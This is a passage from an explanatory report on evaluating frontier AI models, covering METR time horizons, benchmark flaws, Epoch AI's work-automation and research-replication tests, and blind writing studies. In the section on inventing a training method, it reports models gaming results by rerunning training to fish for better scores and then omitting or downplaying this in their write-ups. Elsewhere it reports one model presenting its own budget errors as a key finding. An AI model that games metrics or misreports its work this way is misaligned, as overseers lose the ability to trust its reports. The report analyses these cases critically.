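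One reason was that many of the tests were unfair. OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59% of them, about 82 problems or 16% of the benchmark, had tests that rejected correct solutions. Some of these tests required details of the original fix that the problem description never mentioned. Even a perfect programmer would have had trouble scoring far above 84% without guessing what the tests required.

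The other reason was contamination, meaning that test material was in a model's training data. The problems and their fixes had been public for years. Every leading model that OpenAI examined could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem description, for at least some of the tasks. A model that has memorized the original fix can also supply the unstated details that an unfair test requires, so a higher score could reflect more memorization.

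OpenAI had a commercial interest in criticizing the benchmark, since Anthropic's Opus 4.5 held the record at the time. But its criticism covered its own models too, and anyone can inspect the problems. METR found the opposite fault when it asked maintainers of some of the projects to review AI-written changes that had passed the tests, and the maintainers would have rejected about half. Systematic evaluation can therefore mislead readers as badly as a hands-on report can, and its precise percentages make the mistake harder to spot.

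### How METR measures a time horizon

"Five more ECI points" means little to most people. METR's time horizon is easier to picture because it uses human working time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. METR collects self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a computer can mark automatically. The version it introduced in January 2026 has 228 tasks, from looking up a fact to jobs that take a person many hours.
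2. Skilled professionals attempt the tasks against the clock. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts (multiply n times together and take the nth root). Where METR has no reliable times, it uses an expert's estimate or the time someone needed to test the task.
3. The AI model attempts each task six times. Software and human reviewers look for runs in which it cheated.
4. METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the task's length. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve passes through 50%.

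If p is the chance of success and t the length of the task, the curve is:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

At p = 50% the left side is zero, so log₂ t = α/β. For example, a model with a two-hour horizon and a β of 0.6 has an 80% chance of success on a task of about 24 minutes, 65% on a one-hour task and 35% on a four-hour task.

A time horizon describes the difficulty of a task, not how long a model can keep working. Fable's nine and a half hours on Mollick's research program do not imply a horizon of that length, because a model usually needs much less time than a person for the same task. A set of a thousand one-hour problems also does not count as a thousand-hour task.

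A model's chance of success can vary widely among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The human times come from people who had never seen the project before, like a new employee or freelancer. Someone who already knows the code would often be much faster, so an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model can do what an experienced employee does in a day.

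### METR's update of November 2026

By early 2026 METR was running out of tasks that were hard enough. It estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, up from about five hours for Opus 4.5 two and a half months earlier. But Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, gave the 95% interval as 5.3 to 66 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). She explained that the interval was so wide because the suite had few very long tasks, and the time humans need for those tasks was more often a guess.

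In May, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its time-horizon chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. It published no more points for six months. Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra both came out during that period, so readers could not then use the chart to check users' excitement about either model.

On 20 November, Kinniment and colleagues published METR's updated measurements, which added much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing figures from The Information, reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon was doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

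These figures roughly agree with the earlier ones. An increase from 12 hours to 40 is about 1.7 doublings, and Astra came out seven months after Opus 4.6, so that is one doubling about every four months. But the two estimates come from different sets of tasks, and the 12-hour figure is very uncertain.

These abilities are getting harder to measure, partly because the tasks are so long. To time a week-long task properly, METR has to pay several professionals for a week each, and some of them will fail. If METR guesses how long the task takes instead, errors in those guesses carry over into the time horizon.

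The other reason is that longer work usually involves decisions that no program can grade. The new suite included some tasks of this kind. In one, models designed evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers judged none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which drew on an article in MIT Technology Review.

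A model can therefore finish a week of programming and still fail to propose one useful test. However, METR's own staff made this judgement about work in their own speciality, where their standards are presumably high. The result also makes "a working week" a misleading summary unless the reader remembers that it applies to work with a checkable answer.

### How far to trust the hours

The most thorough statistical criticism comes from Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, who reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models. METR's curve assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for an AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian let the data decide. Their simpler model replaces log₂ t in the formula with a flexible curve that can rise steeply in some places and hardly at all in others:

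ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β f(log₂ t)

The fitted curve is close to a straight line except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat, so a half-hour task in METR's suite is not much harder for an AI than a three-minute one. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although these tenfold increases look equally large on METR's chart.

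They tested the new curve by fitting it to some families of tasks and using it to predict the results on others. It predicted them better than the straight line did on all twelve measures they tried. Much of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, such as GPT-4o, so the criticism applies mainly to the older part of the chart. The jumps of 2025 and 2026 took place where the line is steep, which if anything makes them more impressive compared with the earlier ones.

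Nguyen and Fithian found further evidence that rerunning a task adds little information. A model's attempts at a given task all had the same result 83% of the time, compared with the roughly 60% expected if the runs were independent.

They then plotted each model's estimated ability (α) without converting it to hours, and after rescaling, the plot almost matched METR's chart. So the chart may be a good picture of rising software ability, much like the ECI, even where the hours are wrong. They do not dispute the exponential growth, but they warn that nobody knows whether the straight line continues beyond the tasks in the suite they studied. The longest of those tasks take about 30 hours, so a model with a horizon of a working week is already outside that range.

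ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, looked at the human times instead. METR treats each task's length as exactly known, although it may come from a few successful attempts or from a guess. ErnestScribbler carried this uncertainty through the whole calculation:

- The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.
- The intervals around individual horizons became 14% wider.
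- Taking failed human attempts into account raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, since a task that many people fail is harder than the successful times suggest.
- If all the human times were wrong in the same direction by as much as people typically differ from one another, horizons would change by a factor of 2.3.

An error of that last kind would turn a 40-hour horizon into anything from about 17 to 92 hours. It would barely affect the doubling time, because multiplying every horizon by the same number moves the trend line up or down without changing its slope. An error that grows with the length of the task could distort the trend. For example, if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, the longest tasks would look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

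METR's own decisions affect its estimates more as the suite saturates. In January it re-estimated 14 models with its enlarged suite, and METR (2026) reported that the new horizons mostly fell within the old intervals. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) points out that the two versions share 155 tasks, so this is not an independent replication. In March METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. The correction shortened recent models' horizons by up to 20% and changed the older ones less.

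There is more reason to doubt the 80% horizon than the 50% one, though it should matter more to users, since few people want an assistant that fails half the time. METR fits a single curve to each model's results on easy and hard tasks, with only two adjustable numbers. As METR (2026) acknowledged, a model that improves on very long tasks can therefore get a flatter curve and a shorter 80% horizon. The LessWrong post *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* estimates that the published 80% horizons are wrong by a factor of about ten.

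This weakens a popular criticism of the chart. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from METR's data with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own internal work. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Those ratios combine METR's least reliable number with an extrapolation from ECI scores, so their size means little. It is still believable that horizons are shorter on real work than the extrapolations suggest, because METR has long warned that its tasks are cleaner than real work and that models do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when automatic checks score it.

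### What users noticed and benchmarks missed

The clearest case of users noticing a gain before it was evident on a standard benchmark is from November 2025. The leading score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 74.9% for GPT-5 in August to 80.9% for Opus 4.5 in November. A six-point gain on a test with that many faulty problems did not suggest a turning point, but programmers said that coding agents had become dependable. METR's time-horizon estimates were closer to their experience, rising from about 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5 to about five hours for Opus 4.5, more than double in under four months. However, the interval for Opus 4.5 was wide enough to include GPT-5's figure, so METR's data alone could not have settled whether capability had jumped.

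Users also notice how a model reaches its answer. Jozefiak wrote that Fable 5's improvement "showed up in the boring parts", such as how well it found the right thing in a large amount of material and how rarely he had to correct it. Cherny described a debugging session in which Fable took measurements, added logs and confirmed the repair before reporting success. A benchmark that only runs the final code does not measure this care, so a model that reaches a correct answer by luck scores just as well, even though users have to spend longer checking its work. Cherny works for Anthropic, but Jozefiak, whose account is similar, does not.

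Specialised benchmarks sometimes support a user whose experience differs from the overall score. Manheim found Fable barely better than Opus on his visual tasks. On ChartQAPro, which asks questions about charts, Mythos 5 beat Opus 4.8 by only 2.2 points in one test condition and 0.6 in the other.

The published scores also don't show how much Fable's safeguards limit it, a weakness some users met within minutes. Several of Anthropic's figures are for Mythos 5, which lacks some of those safeguards. On ProgramBench, Mythos 5 scored 84% to 93% and Opus 4.8 scored 79% to 88%, but a Fable customer could not get Mythos 5's result because Fable's classifiers block the tasks. Mowshowitz argued that if Fable passes a question to Opus 4.8, the benchmark should count Opus's answer, because that is what a customer receives. He also wanted Anthropic to publish how often the safeguards intervened on each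 test, which would have been more useful to a biologist than Fable's position on any index.

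## Research, professional work and writing judged by specialists

Software can check a proof in Lean, but it can't reliably tell whether a chart is cluttered or a research idea is worth pursuing. People who do such work for a living can judge both. Mollick uses his own expertise to judge models' work, but he also picks the tasks, sets the standard and often corrects the model along the way. Several organisations have tested models on similar work with fixed tasks and stated standards, and their verdicts are mostly harsher than his.

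### Epoch AI's attempts to automate its own work

In February 2026 Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, tested whether the best agents then available could do his job. As he describes in Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, he chose three tasks that people had done there, most of them his own, because they needed long planning, creativity and taste. The agents failed all three, though Ho expected that to change by the end of the decade.

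Epoch AI published a larger version in October. Six models each attempted 11 tasks from five kinds of work: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that each model got about as much context as a new employee would, plus its own workspace and Google account. Each model had one attempt at each task and no human help. Epoch's researchers graded the work by hand against a rubric listing the requirements they would apply to an employee.

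*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average score of 65%, where 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand over the task. The leading models did best on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, struggled even with this kind of work.

The leading models did worse when they had to pick up a pattern from examples or use judgement. In one graphic design task, Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch's style but still put too much information into its chart, while Epoch's own designer drew a clean, simple one.

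Astra made a more serious mistake in a pilot experiment on other AI models. It set the token budget, which limits how much text a model can produce on each run, so low that 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It should have raised the limit and repeated those runs, but it reported the failures as a key finding about what the models could do. This would have misled anyone who trusted its write-up.

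### Why a 65% draft is still a rejected draft

Epoch would have rejected this work or sent it back for revision every time if employees had submitted it. A rubric score can make such work seem closer to acceptable than it is, partly because the requirements differ in difficulty, and the missing 35% may contain most of the hard work. Hong and colleagues found that models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that someone could run.

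Finding the errors in a model's draft also takes time. Suppose a report takes an employee ten hours, and the parts the model got right would have taken four of them. If an editor needs two hours to identify those parts, and the rest still takes six, the draft saves two hours. If the editor misses an error like Astra's, the saving may be negative.

One serious failure can also make the rest of the work useless. Even if Astra had written flawless code and clear prose around its false finding, and rightly earned credit for both on a rubric, Epoch couldn't have published the result.

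Epoch may remove a task from its test once a model does it well enough. It removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 produced an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time, and it now partly automates that step in its daily work. This is sensible, since an easy task no longer separates the models, but it leaves only tasks that models fail. The result that "no model met the standard on any task" therefore applies only to the remaining tasks, and doesn't mean that Epoch has found no use for AI.

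### Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra

Anthropic released Fable 5.2 within three weeks of the October report, so Epoch's figures for the best available models were soon out of date. In November Hong reported on six recent models, including Fable 5.2, which averaged 82%, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which averaged 65%. None of the six met the employee standard on any task, but two Claude models analysed a data centre at the level Epoch expects of a contractor.

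If the two rounds are comparable, Fable gained 17 points from one version to the next while OpenAI's best model did not improve. That would justify some of the enthusiasm for Fable 5.2. But the averages come from few tasks. With 11 tasks, one draft scoring 60 points below a model's usual level would lower its average by more than five points. A 17-point gap is probably too large for one bad draft to explain, but two or three could account for most of it.

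Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are tied for first on Epoch's capability index, so this gap was predictable only from users' complaints that one of the models has trouble understanding what people want. A model with that problem will struggle to produce a clear chart or a useful report.

Hong also found that all six models reused existing ideas on research tasks, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. Fable 5.2's 182-page paper for Mollick had a similar problem. Mollick wrote in his post about the model that its unevenness was "no longer about simple errors or hallucinations", which made it harder to describe. Epoch's rubrics are one way to describe this unevenness.

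Epoch alone set the standards in these tests, and a newspaper or a law firm would write different rubrics and might rank the models differently. In Platformer's *How much of my boss's job can AI do?*, a journalist at the newsletter recalls building an agent that took assignments from the editor and wrote the journalist's usual section. The agent did fairly well, but not well enough to replace the journalist. Six months later, the journalist gave Fable 5 the editor's job as well. An editor who decides what to publish applies a real professional standard, but without a written rubric, outsiders can't tell how strict it was or repeat the test with the next model.

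### Freelance projects and office files

The Remote Labor Index uses paid freelance work, so it doesn't rely on one employer. Its 240 projects cover fields such as architecture, animation, audio, data analysis and web apps. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that they came from 358 freelancers and were worth $600 each on average. Human evaluators compare the AI's work on each project with what a paid professional delivered, and the "automation rate" is the share of projects on which they judge the AI's work at least as good.

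When the index first appeared, the best agent completed six projects, or 2.5%. About eight months later, Fable 5 reached 15.8%, against 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The evaluators used a better harness for the three newer models, so the rise from 2.5% reflects both better models and the better harness. The comparison between Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 is fairer because both used the newer harness.

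Fable completed about 38 projects to a professional standard and Opus about 20. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large. This is some of the best evidence for the users who called Fable a leap, because strangers chose the projects and people judged the results against a professional's work. Fable still fell short of the professional standard on about five out of six projects.

The original failures were seldom subtle. A reader commenting on Epoch's post noted that 45.6% of them involved work below a professional standard and another 35.7% incomplete or malformed files.

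A modest improvement in quality can double the number of acceptable projects. Suppose the quality of a model's work follows a bell curve, and only work above a high threshold passes. Raising the share that passes from 8.3% to 15.8% requires shifting the whole curve up by about 0.38 standard deviations. If someone picked one piece of work from each model at random, the better model's piece would be of higher quality only about 61% of the time.

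In GDPval-AA, a test of office work, an AI judge compares two models' output. Mowshowitz reported in June that Fable led Opus 4.8 by 42 Elo points, which corresponds to winning 56% of comparisons. The two tests use different tasks, so their figures needn't match. Someone who compared the two models' drafts side by side could fairly call Fable slightly better, while someone who needed work good enough to sell could fairly say it had doubled in usefulness.

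Fable's weakness was more obvious on long office projects. AA-Briefcase, a benchmark from Artificial Analysis, gives a model thousands of emails, chat threads, meeting transcripts and data exports from a project lasting several weeks. Fable 5 satisfied more of the rubric than any other model. But it met every requirement on only 3% of the 91 tasks, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*. On 31 tasks, no model met even half of the requirements.

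The overall ranking combines the rubric with two sets of direct comparisons, one for the quality of the analysis and one for presentation. Fable came first overall in June, but Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Opus 4.8 was tied for the lead on presentation. A manager who judges reports mainly by presentation could therefore have seen no leap between the two models.

### Problems from eleven specialist fields

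SemiAnalysis built its GDPx benchmark with 14 specialised data companies, which helped write tasks that represent each field. The tasks are much harder than those in most new benchmarks. When SemiAnalysis released GDPx on 1 November, the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 12%. By 26 November, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 19.3% and Fable 5.2 had reached 16.4%.

Astra's lead over Fable is equivalent to about six tasks out of 206, which could easily be luck. Safety classifiers also affect the ranking, because they sometimes stop both companies' models from working on cybersecurity, biology and alignment (research on making AI do what people intend). Kan and colleagues therefore published another ranking without those three fields, which also gives partial credit in law and finance. They argue that either ranking could be called correct. The one that counts refusals is more useful to a biologist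 who wants to know what she is paying for, and the other to someone interested in how capable the models are.

This test was published in the same month as Hong's, but the two rank the models differently. Astra leads slightly on GDPx, while Fable leads by 17 points on Epoch's assignments. The tasks probably explain most of the difference. GDPx rewards solving extremely difficult technical problems. Epoch's assignments are less technically difficult, but the model has to work out what a reader needs and leave out everything else.

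Kan and colleagues have a different explanation for why opinion on social media had turned against Astra. They think most influencers don't work on problems hard enough to test frontier models, so their verdicts mainly reflect how pleasant a model is to work with. They call OpenAI's latest models "extremely unpleasant" and give Google's Gemini 4 Neon as an example of a pleasant model. Some users, including Taelin, had called Neon the best model in the world, but it ranked sixth on GDPx with 10.1%.

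Their explanation may be right about Neon, but it doesn't fully explain the complaints about Astra. Epoch's graders, who marked finished work against written requirements, also found Astra much weaker than Fable. A model that misunderstands an assignment will be unpleasant to work with and deliver worse work.

### Code that a maintainer would accept

When METR asked the maintainers who decide which changes go into software projects, it found that a change can pass every automatic test and still be too messy to accept. FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, tries to measure whether a project's maintainer would merge a model's change.

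Fable 5 did far better than its rivals on the first version. Vellum's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5 Benchmarks Explained* gives Anthropic's figures for the hardest group of tasks as 29.3% for Fable, 13.4% for Opus 4.8 and 5.7% for GPT-5.5. Anthropic also reported that Fable scored highest on FrontierCode at only medium effort, so the result doesn't depend on giving it a very long time to think.

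Cognition replaced the benchmark with FrontierCode 2.0 on 27 October. In November Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on the new version, the highest score in Anthropic's comparison, so the best model's changes still failed about half the time. This score can't be compared with June's 29.3% to measure improvement, because the June figure covers only the hardest tasks in an older test.

That finding can be consistent with the merge rate of over 90% in Hua's study, because most of those developers merged their own changes. A maintainer who has to look after code for years applies a very different standard from a developer who is happy with a quick fix to a personal project, so the same model can satisfy the developer but not the maintainer.

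Anthropic reported a more than twofold gain on the hardest FrontierCode tasks, similar to Fable's gain on the Remote Labor Index. The FrontierCode evidence is weaker because Anthropic published the comparison when it launched the product, and Cognition, which sells coding agents, also has a commercial interest. Still, on both tests, which cover quite different work, about twice as much of Fable's output met a demanding standard.

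### Inventing a training method

Epoch AI has also tested whether models can do a whole research project in machine learning. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the test, in which a model must match a recent human discovery without having read about it. The discovery was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a post-training method in which a language model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Post-training improves a model after it has learned from a huge collection of text.

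The experiment went as follows:

1. Epoch gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 a strong existing method as a starting point and asked each to invent something better.
2. Each model could use 3,000 hours of computing on a graphics processor, worth thousands of dollars. Neither had internet access.
3. The models had to think of ideas, program them, run the experiments, interpret the results and decide what to try next.
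4. Epoch compared their improvement over the starting point with the improvement from SDPO.

Sol at first seemed to achieve 35% of SDPO's gain. But its method made training much slower, and when Epoch compared the methods after similar amounts of time, the figure fell to 15%. Even that gain seemed to come from copying older methods that Sol had access to. Epoch put Fable's figure at 2%, which is no real improvement.

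The models' own reports were much more favorable. When they stopped making progress, both models repeated nearly identical training runs and took advantage of the random variation in scores. If the scores have a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average, even if the method has no effect. The transcripts show that both models knew this would inflate their scores. Fable described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (copies of the model saved during training).

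Fable's write-up included only a passing mention of the reruns, and Sol's omitted them. Both covered their methods in detail but gave little credit to the earlier work those methods were based on. Owen and Bye are unsure whether to call this cheating, confusion or incoherence. Whatever the cause, a person had to check everything, which removes much of the benefit of automating research.

While Epoch was finishing the study, newer models came out that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score with a partial reconstruction of SDPO. It did not credit SDPO, although it had searched the code it was given for that word. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several bad results. Epoch also gave Fable 5 the paper's text. None of these attempts matched the original, so the models had trouble making even a known idea work.

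A test like this stops being useful once new models have been trained on the answer, so Epoch will need a new discovery for each generation. The comparison is also strict. SDPO's inventors published it because it worked, and we don't know how many other researchers spent as much computing on ideas that failed. A typical human team given the same 3,000 hours might not have matched SDPO either. The result shows that the models fell well short of one successful human project, but it is weaker evidence of how they compare with an average one.

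### Why Mollick liked papers that specialists might reject

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two unpublished research questions, so the agents could not have memorized the answers. The agents did all the engineering, but the questions' original authors, who were stricter judges, rejected both results.

Mollick, by contrast, thought that Fable 5.2 had written a better paper than he would expect from a second-year doctoral student. The judges were doing different things, which helps explain why their opinions differed.

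| Research | Who judged it | Standard | What helped the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mollick's AI-written papers | Mollick | Work by a second-year doctoral student | Knowledge of the field |
| Kirgis and colleagues' two questions | The questions' original authors | Whether they accepted the result | Their own unpublished research on the same question |
| Epoch's training method | Epoch AI's researchers | The measured gain from SDPO | Scores, code and transcripts of the models' work |

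These verdicts are compatible because Mollick was judging promise, sophistication and effort, while the other judges were deciding whether the research had succeeded. A doctoral student, for example, can write an impressive second-year paper that no journal would accept.

Access to the underlying work matters at least as much. Epoch's researchers found the problem by examining the runs. Fable's write-up alone would have shown them only a detailed description of a new method with an apparent improvement. Someone who commissions a paper in one prompt usually starts with the finished text, which may omit some of what the model did. For a social science paper, the equivalent check would be to rerun the analysis from the raw data and look for tests that the model ran but didn't report.

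The judges in the stricter tests may have their own biases, since researchers who have spent months on a question could be too attached to their approach. Two questions are also far too few to estimate how often agents produce acceptable research. Expert judgement takes a lot of time and effort. For each new question, someone has to find researchers with unpublished work, let agents attempt the same question and persuade the researchers to read the results carefully, and a newer model may be available by the time they finish.

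### Blind tests of fiction and poetry

Writers can't agree on a rubric for a good story, so the fairest tests hide who wrote each text. Tuhin Chakrabarty, Jane Ginsburg and Paramveer Dhillon ran one of the most informative of these tests in 2025. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* found that preference under only one condition.

In one study, writers trained in creative writing programmes imitated 50 award-winning authors in excerpts of up to 450 words, and so did ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A group of 159 trained writers and ordinary readers then compared the excerpts in pairs without knowing which came from a machine.

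When the models worked from a prompt alone, the expert readers strongly preferred the human writers. The odds ratio was 0.16 for faithfulness to the author's style and 0.13 for quality of writing, where 1 means no preference and lower numbers mean a preference for the human writers. Ordinary readers gave mixed verdicts. After the researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT on each author's complete works, the experts preferred its writing, with odds ratios of 8.16 for style and 1.87 for quality.

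Fine-tuning seems to have worked by removing traits that readers associate with AI, such as frequent clichés. The best AI-text detector flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Fine-tuning and generating the text cost a median of $81 per author.

So one user can call a model hopeless at imitating a favourite novelist, and another can call it uncanny, because they set it up differently. Most people who try a new model only prompt it, and experts disliked the writing produced that way. The experiment used older models than Fable, so its odds ratios don't measure the quality of Fable's prose. It also tested passages of at most 450 words, which is too short to show whether a model can construct a novel.

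Ordinary readers can be much easier to please. In a 2024 study, *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably*, Brian Porter and Edouard Machery showed 1,634 people poems by famous poets and by ChatGPT. The participants identified the authorship correctly only 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. A separate group rated the AI poems higher. Porter and Machery suggest that the AI poems were simpler, and that readers mistook the difficulty of the human poems for incoherence produced by AI.

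AI-generated pictures have also become harder to recognize. American adults could identify images from early versions of the generator Midjourney about 71% of the time, compared with 54% for models released since 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026). These figures show that the images look plausible, but not that an art director would choose them. Similarly, the poetry study doesn't show that ChatGPT writes better than the poets it imitated.

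Users' opinions of Fable's creative work are mixed, and these users knew which model they were judging. Mollick found its first Auden course joyless but compared its launch video to a human expert's work. He had asked for something with "a visceral impact on people". A fair test of the video would mix it with several that human programmers had made from the same request, hide who made each one, and ask viewers and professional animators to rank them separately.

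Nobody does this for every release, because it takes time and skilled readers have to be paid. AI judges are much cheaper. For example, EQ-Bench, a public leaderboard for creative writing, has used a Claude model to score entries. Such a ranking can be useful for comparing drafts in bulk, but it reflects one model's ratings. In her November tests, Hong found that models rated their own output above better human work.

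An AI judge may rate prose or design that resembles its own more highly, even when the models' names are hidden. Mollick, for example, couldn't tell from AI judges' blind votes on his 3D worlds whether people would like them.

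## What the reports say about the pace of change

A test graded by specialists measures a model on one date, so it can't show whether models are improving faster than before. Users often conclude from a single impressive release that progress is speeding up. Some forecasters now expect AI to replace human AI researchers in 2027, so it matters whether users can judge how fast models are improving.

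### Why steady progress can feel sudden

Suppose a job has 200 steps that must all succeed. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes about 13% of such jobs (0.99²⁰⁰). At 99.5% it finishes 37%, and at 99.9% it finishes 82%. The best and worst of these agents would differ by less than one percentage point on a test of single steps, but a user would see the best agent finish about six times as many jobs.

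The table shows what happens if new models come out at regular intervals and each makes half as many errors as the last.

| Errors per step | Ten-step jobs finished | 200-step jobs finished |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 66% | 0.03% |
| 2% | 82% | 2% |
| 1% | 90% | 13% |
| 0.5% | 95% | 37% |
| 0.25% | 98% | 61% |
| 0.125% | 99% | 78% |

If the rate of progress were constant across releases, someone with 200-step jobs would find the first two models useless and then see the success rate climb from 2% to 61% in three releases. Someone with ten-step jobs would have seen most of the improvement by then and might not understand the excitement.

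This arithmetic assumes that errors are independent and that the agent never fixes one. Real agents do fix errors, and small gains in this skill have large effects. An agent that makes an error on 1% of steps finishes 13% of the jobs if it fixes none of its errors, 37% if it fixes half, and 82% if it fixes nine in ten. A new model that makes half as many errors and also starts to fix half of those would raise the completion rate from 13% to 61% in one release.

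Errors are not independent either, because some tasks are too hard for a model and others are easy. This makes the change less sudden. If GPT-5 had the same chance of failing in every minute of work, its time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success would imply one of about 44 minutes at 80%. METR's figure was 25 minutes, according to the LessWrong thread *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). METR's 80% figures are less reliable than its 50% ones, but the gap suggests that success falls off more gradually as tasks get longer than it would with a constant chance of failure.

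The same effect appears in METR's chart. Mollick counts eight doublings in the length of task a model can do, from four minutes of human work to 17 hours in April 2026. After six doublings, a model could do about four hours of work, and the seventh took it past eight. A person whose typical job takes a full day could therefore have dismissed the first six doublings and been astonished by the seventh.

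### Thresholds of usefulness

People also change their habits abruptly. Suppose a chart takes an employee 60 minutes to make by hand. Requesting and checking an AI version takes 20 minutes, and if it is bad, she throws it away and makes the chart herself. The AI saves her time on average only if it succeeds more than a third of the time. If its success rate rises from 30% to 40%, she should go from never using it to always using it, although her productivity hardly changes because she saves an average of only four minutes per chart.

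Epoch AI dropped its chart task from the test and began to automate it once Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably. Hong and colleagues expect the same to happen to other tasks as models reach the standard for each, and think this could explain why AI's economic effects have lagged behind its benchmark scores. On their account, a model's score on a rubric may rise from 40% to 65% without changing anything at work, and then a smaller gain may change a great deal.

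Dropping the task also removed the improvement from Epoch's average score. A user who makes charts all day would have noticed a large change that the remaining tasks could not show.

### How release dates create leaps

Steady progress can also reach users as a leap when a company holds a model back. Because Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to selected partners, most people did not see the new class of model in their own work until Fable 5 came out two months later. They then got those two months of progress at once, along with whatever progress Anthropic had made before April.

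Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that someone who looks only at public models can argue that progress jumped once, at Mythos, and otherwise continued at the same rate. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) He thinks the scores of Anthropic's internal models rule this out, because those scores continue to rise faster than the old trend. Most users have never tried the internal models, so their impressions can't show whether he is right.

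### Measuring a jump in years

To find out whether a release really broke the trend, researchers can convert its score into time:

jump in years = (new score − score predicted by the earlier trend) / yearly slope of that trend

If a score normally rises by ten points a year and a new model scores five points above the prediction for its release date, the jump is half a year. A model can set a record and still have a jump of zero, since new records are expected when the trend is rising. A real discontinuity is a jump that is large in years and too large to be a measurement error.

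Claude Opus 4.6 is a good test case because its time horizon seemed to rise so fast. Cotra puts it at about 12 hours, against about five for Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released two and a half months earlier. That is an increase of 1.26 doublings. From 2019 to 2025 the horizon had doubled about 1.7 times a year, or once every seven months, so the trend predicted only 0.36 doublings between the two releases. The remaining 0.9 doublings equal about half a year of progress at that rate.

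The answer depends heavily on which trend and which measurement are used. Daniel Kokotajlo estimates a current doubling time of four months in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026). All three work at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The table uses both trends and both ends of METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6.

| Horizon of Opus 4.6 | If the trend doubles every seven months | If it doubles every four months |
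|---|---|---|
| 5.3 hours (low end) | 2 months behind | 2 months behind |
| 12 hours (estimate) | 6 months ahead | 3 months ahead |
| 66 hours (high end) | 2 years ahead | 1 year ahead |

Depending on which trend it is compared with, Opus 4.6 may have been a leap of two years or slightly smaller than expected. This range doesn't include the uncertainty in Opus 4.5's score, which is the starting point for both trends. The faster trend is based partly on Opus 4.6 itself, which makes that model's jump look smaller.

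ErnestScribbler considered whether METR's human working times are all too long or too short by the same factor. That error would matter less here, because it would change both models' horizons by the same factor and leave the jump unchanged.

A deeper objection, made by Lewis (2026) in *General capability*, is that nobody has a scale on which each unit always means the same amount of improvement, as a degree does for temperature. Without such a scale, "big leap" has no clear meaning. Converting scores to years helps, because it replaces the question of how much better a model is with the question of when the old trend would have reached its score. But a record lies beyond all earlier scores, so answering that question still requires extrapolating the trend, and a straight line in hours gives a different answer from a straight line in doublings.

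### November 2025

Programmers have praised the models of November 2025 in unusually strong terms. Max Woolf, who had been sceptical of coding agents, wrote that Opus 4.5 and its successors were "an order of magnitude better" than models from just months before. Paul Ford, who used to run a software consultancy, estimated that he would once have charged $350,000 for a data conversion that he now did himself with Claude Code. Chris Ashworth, who makes software for theatres and distrusts generative AI, called Claude Code "astonishing".

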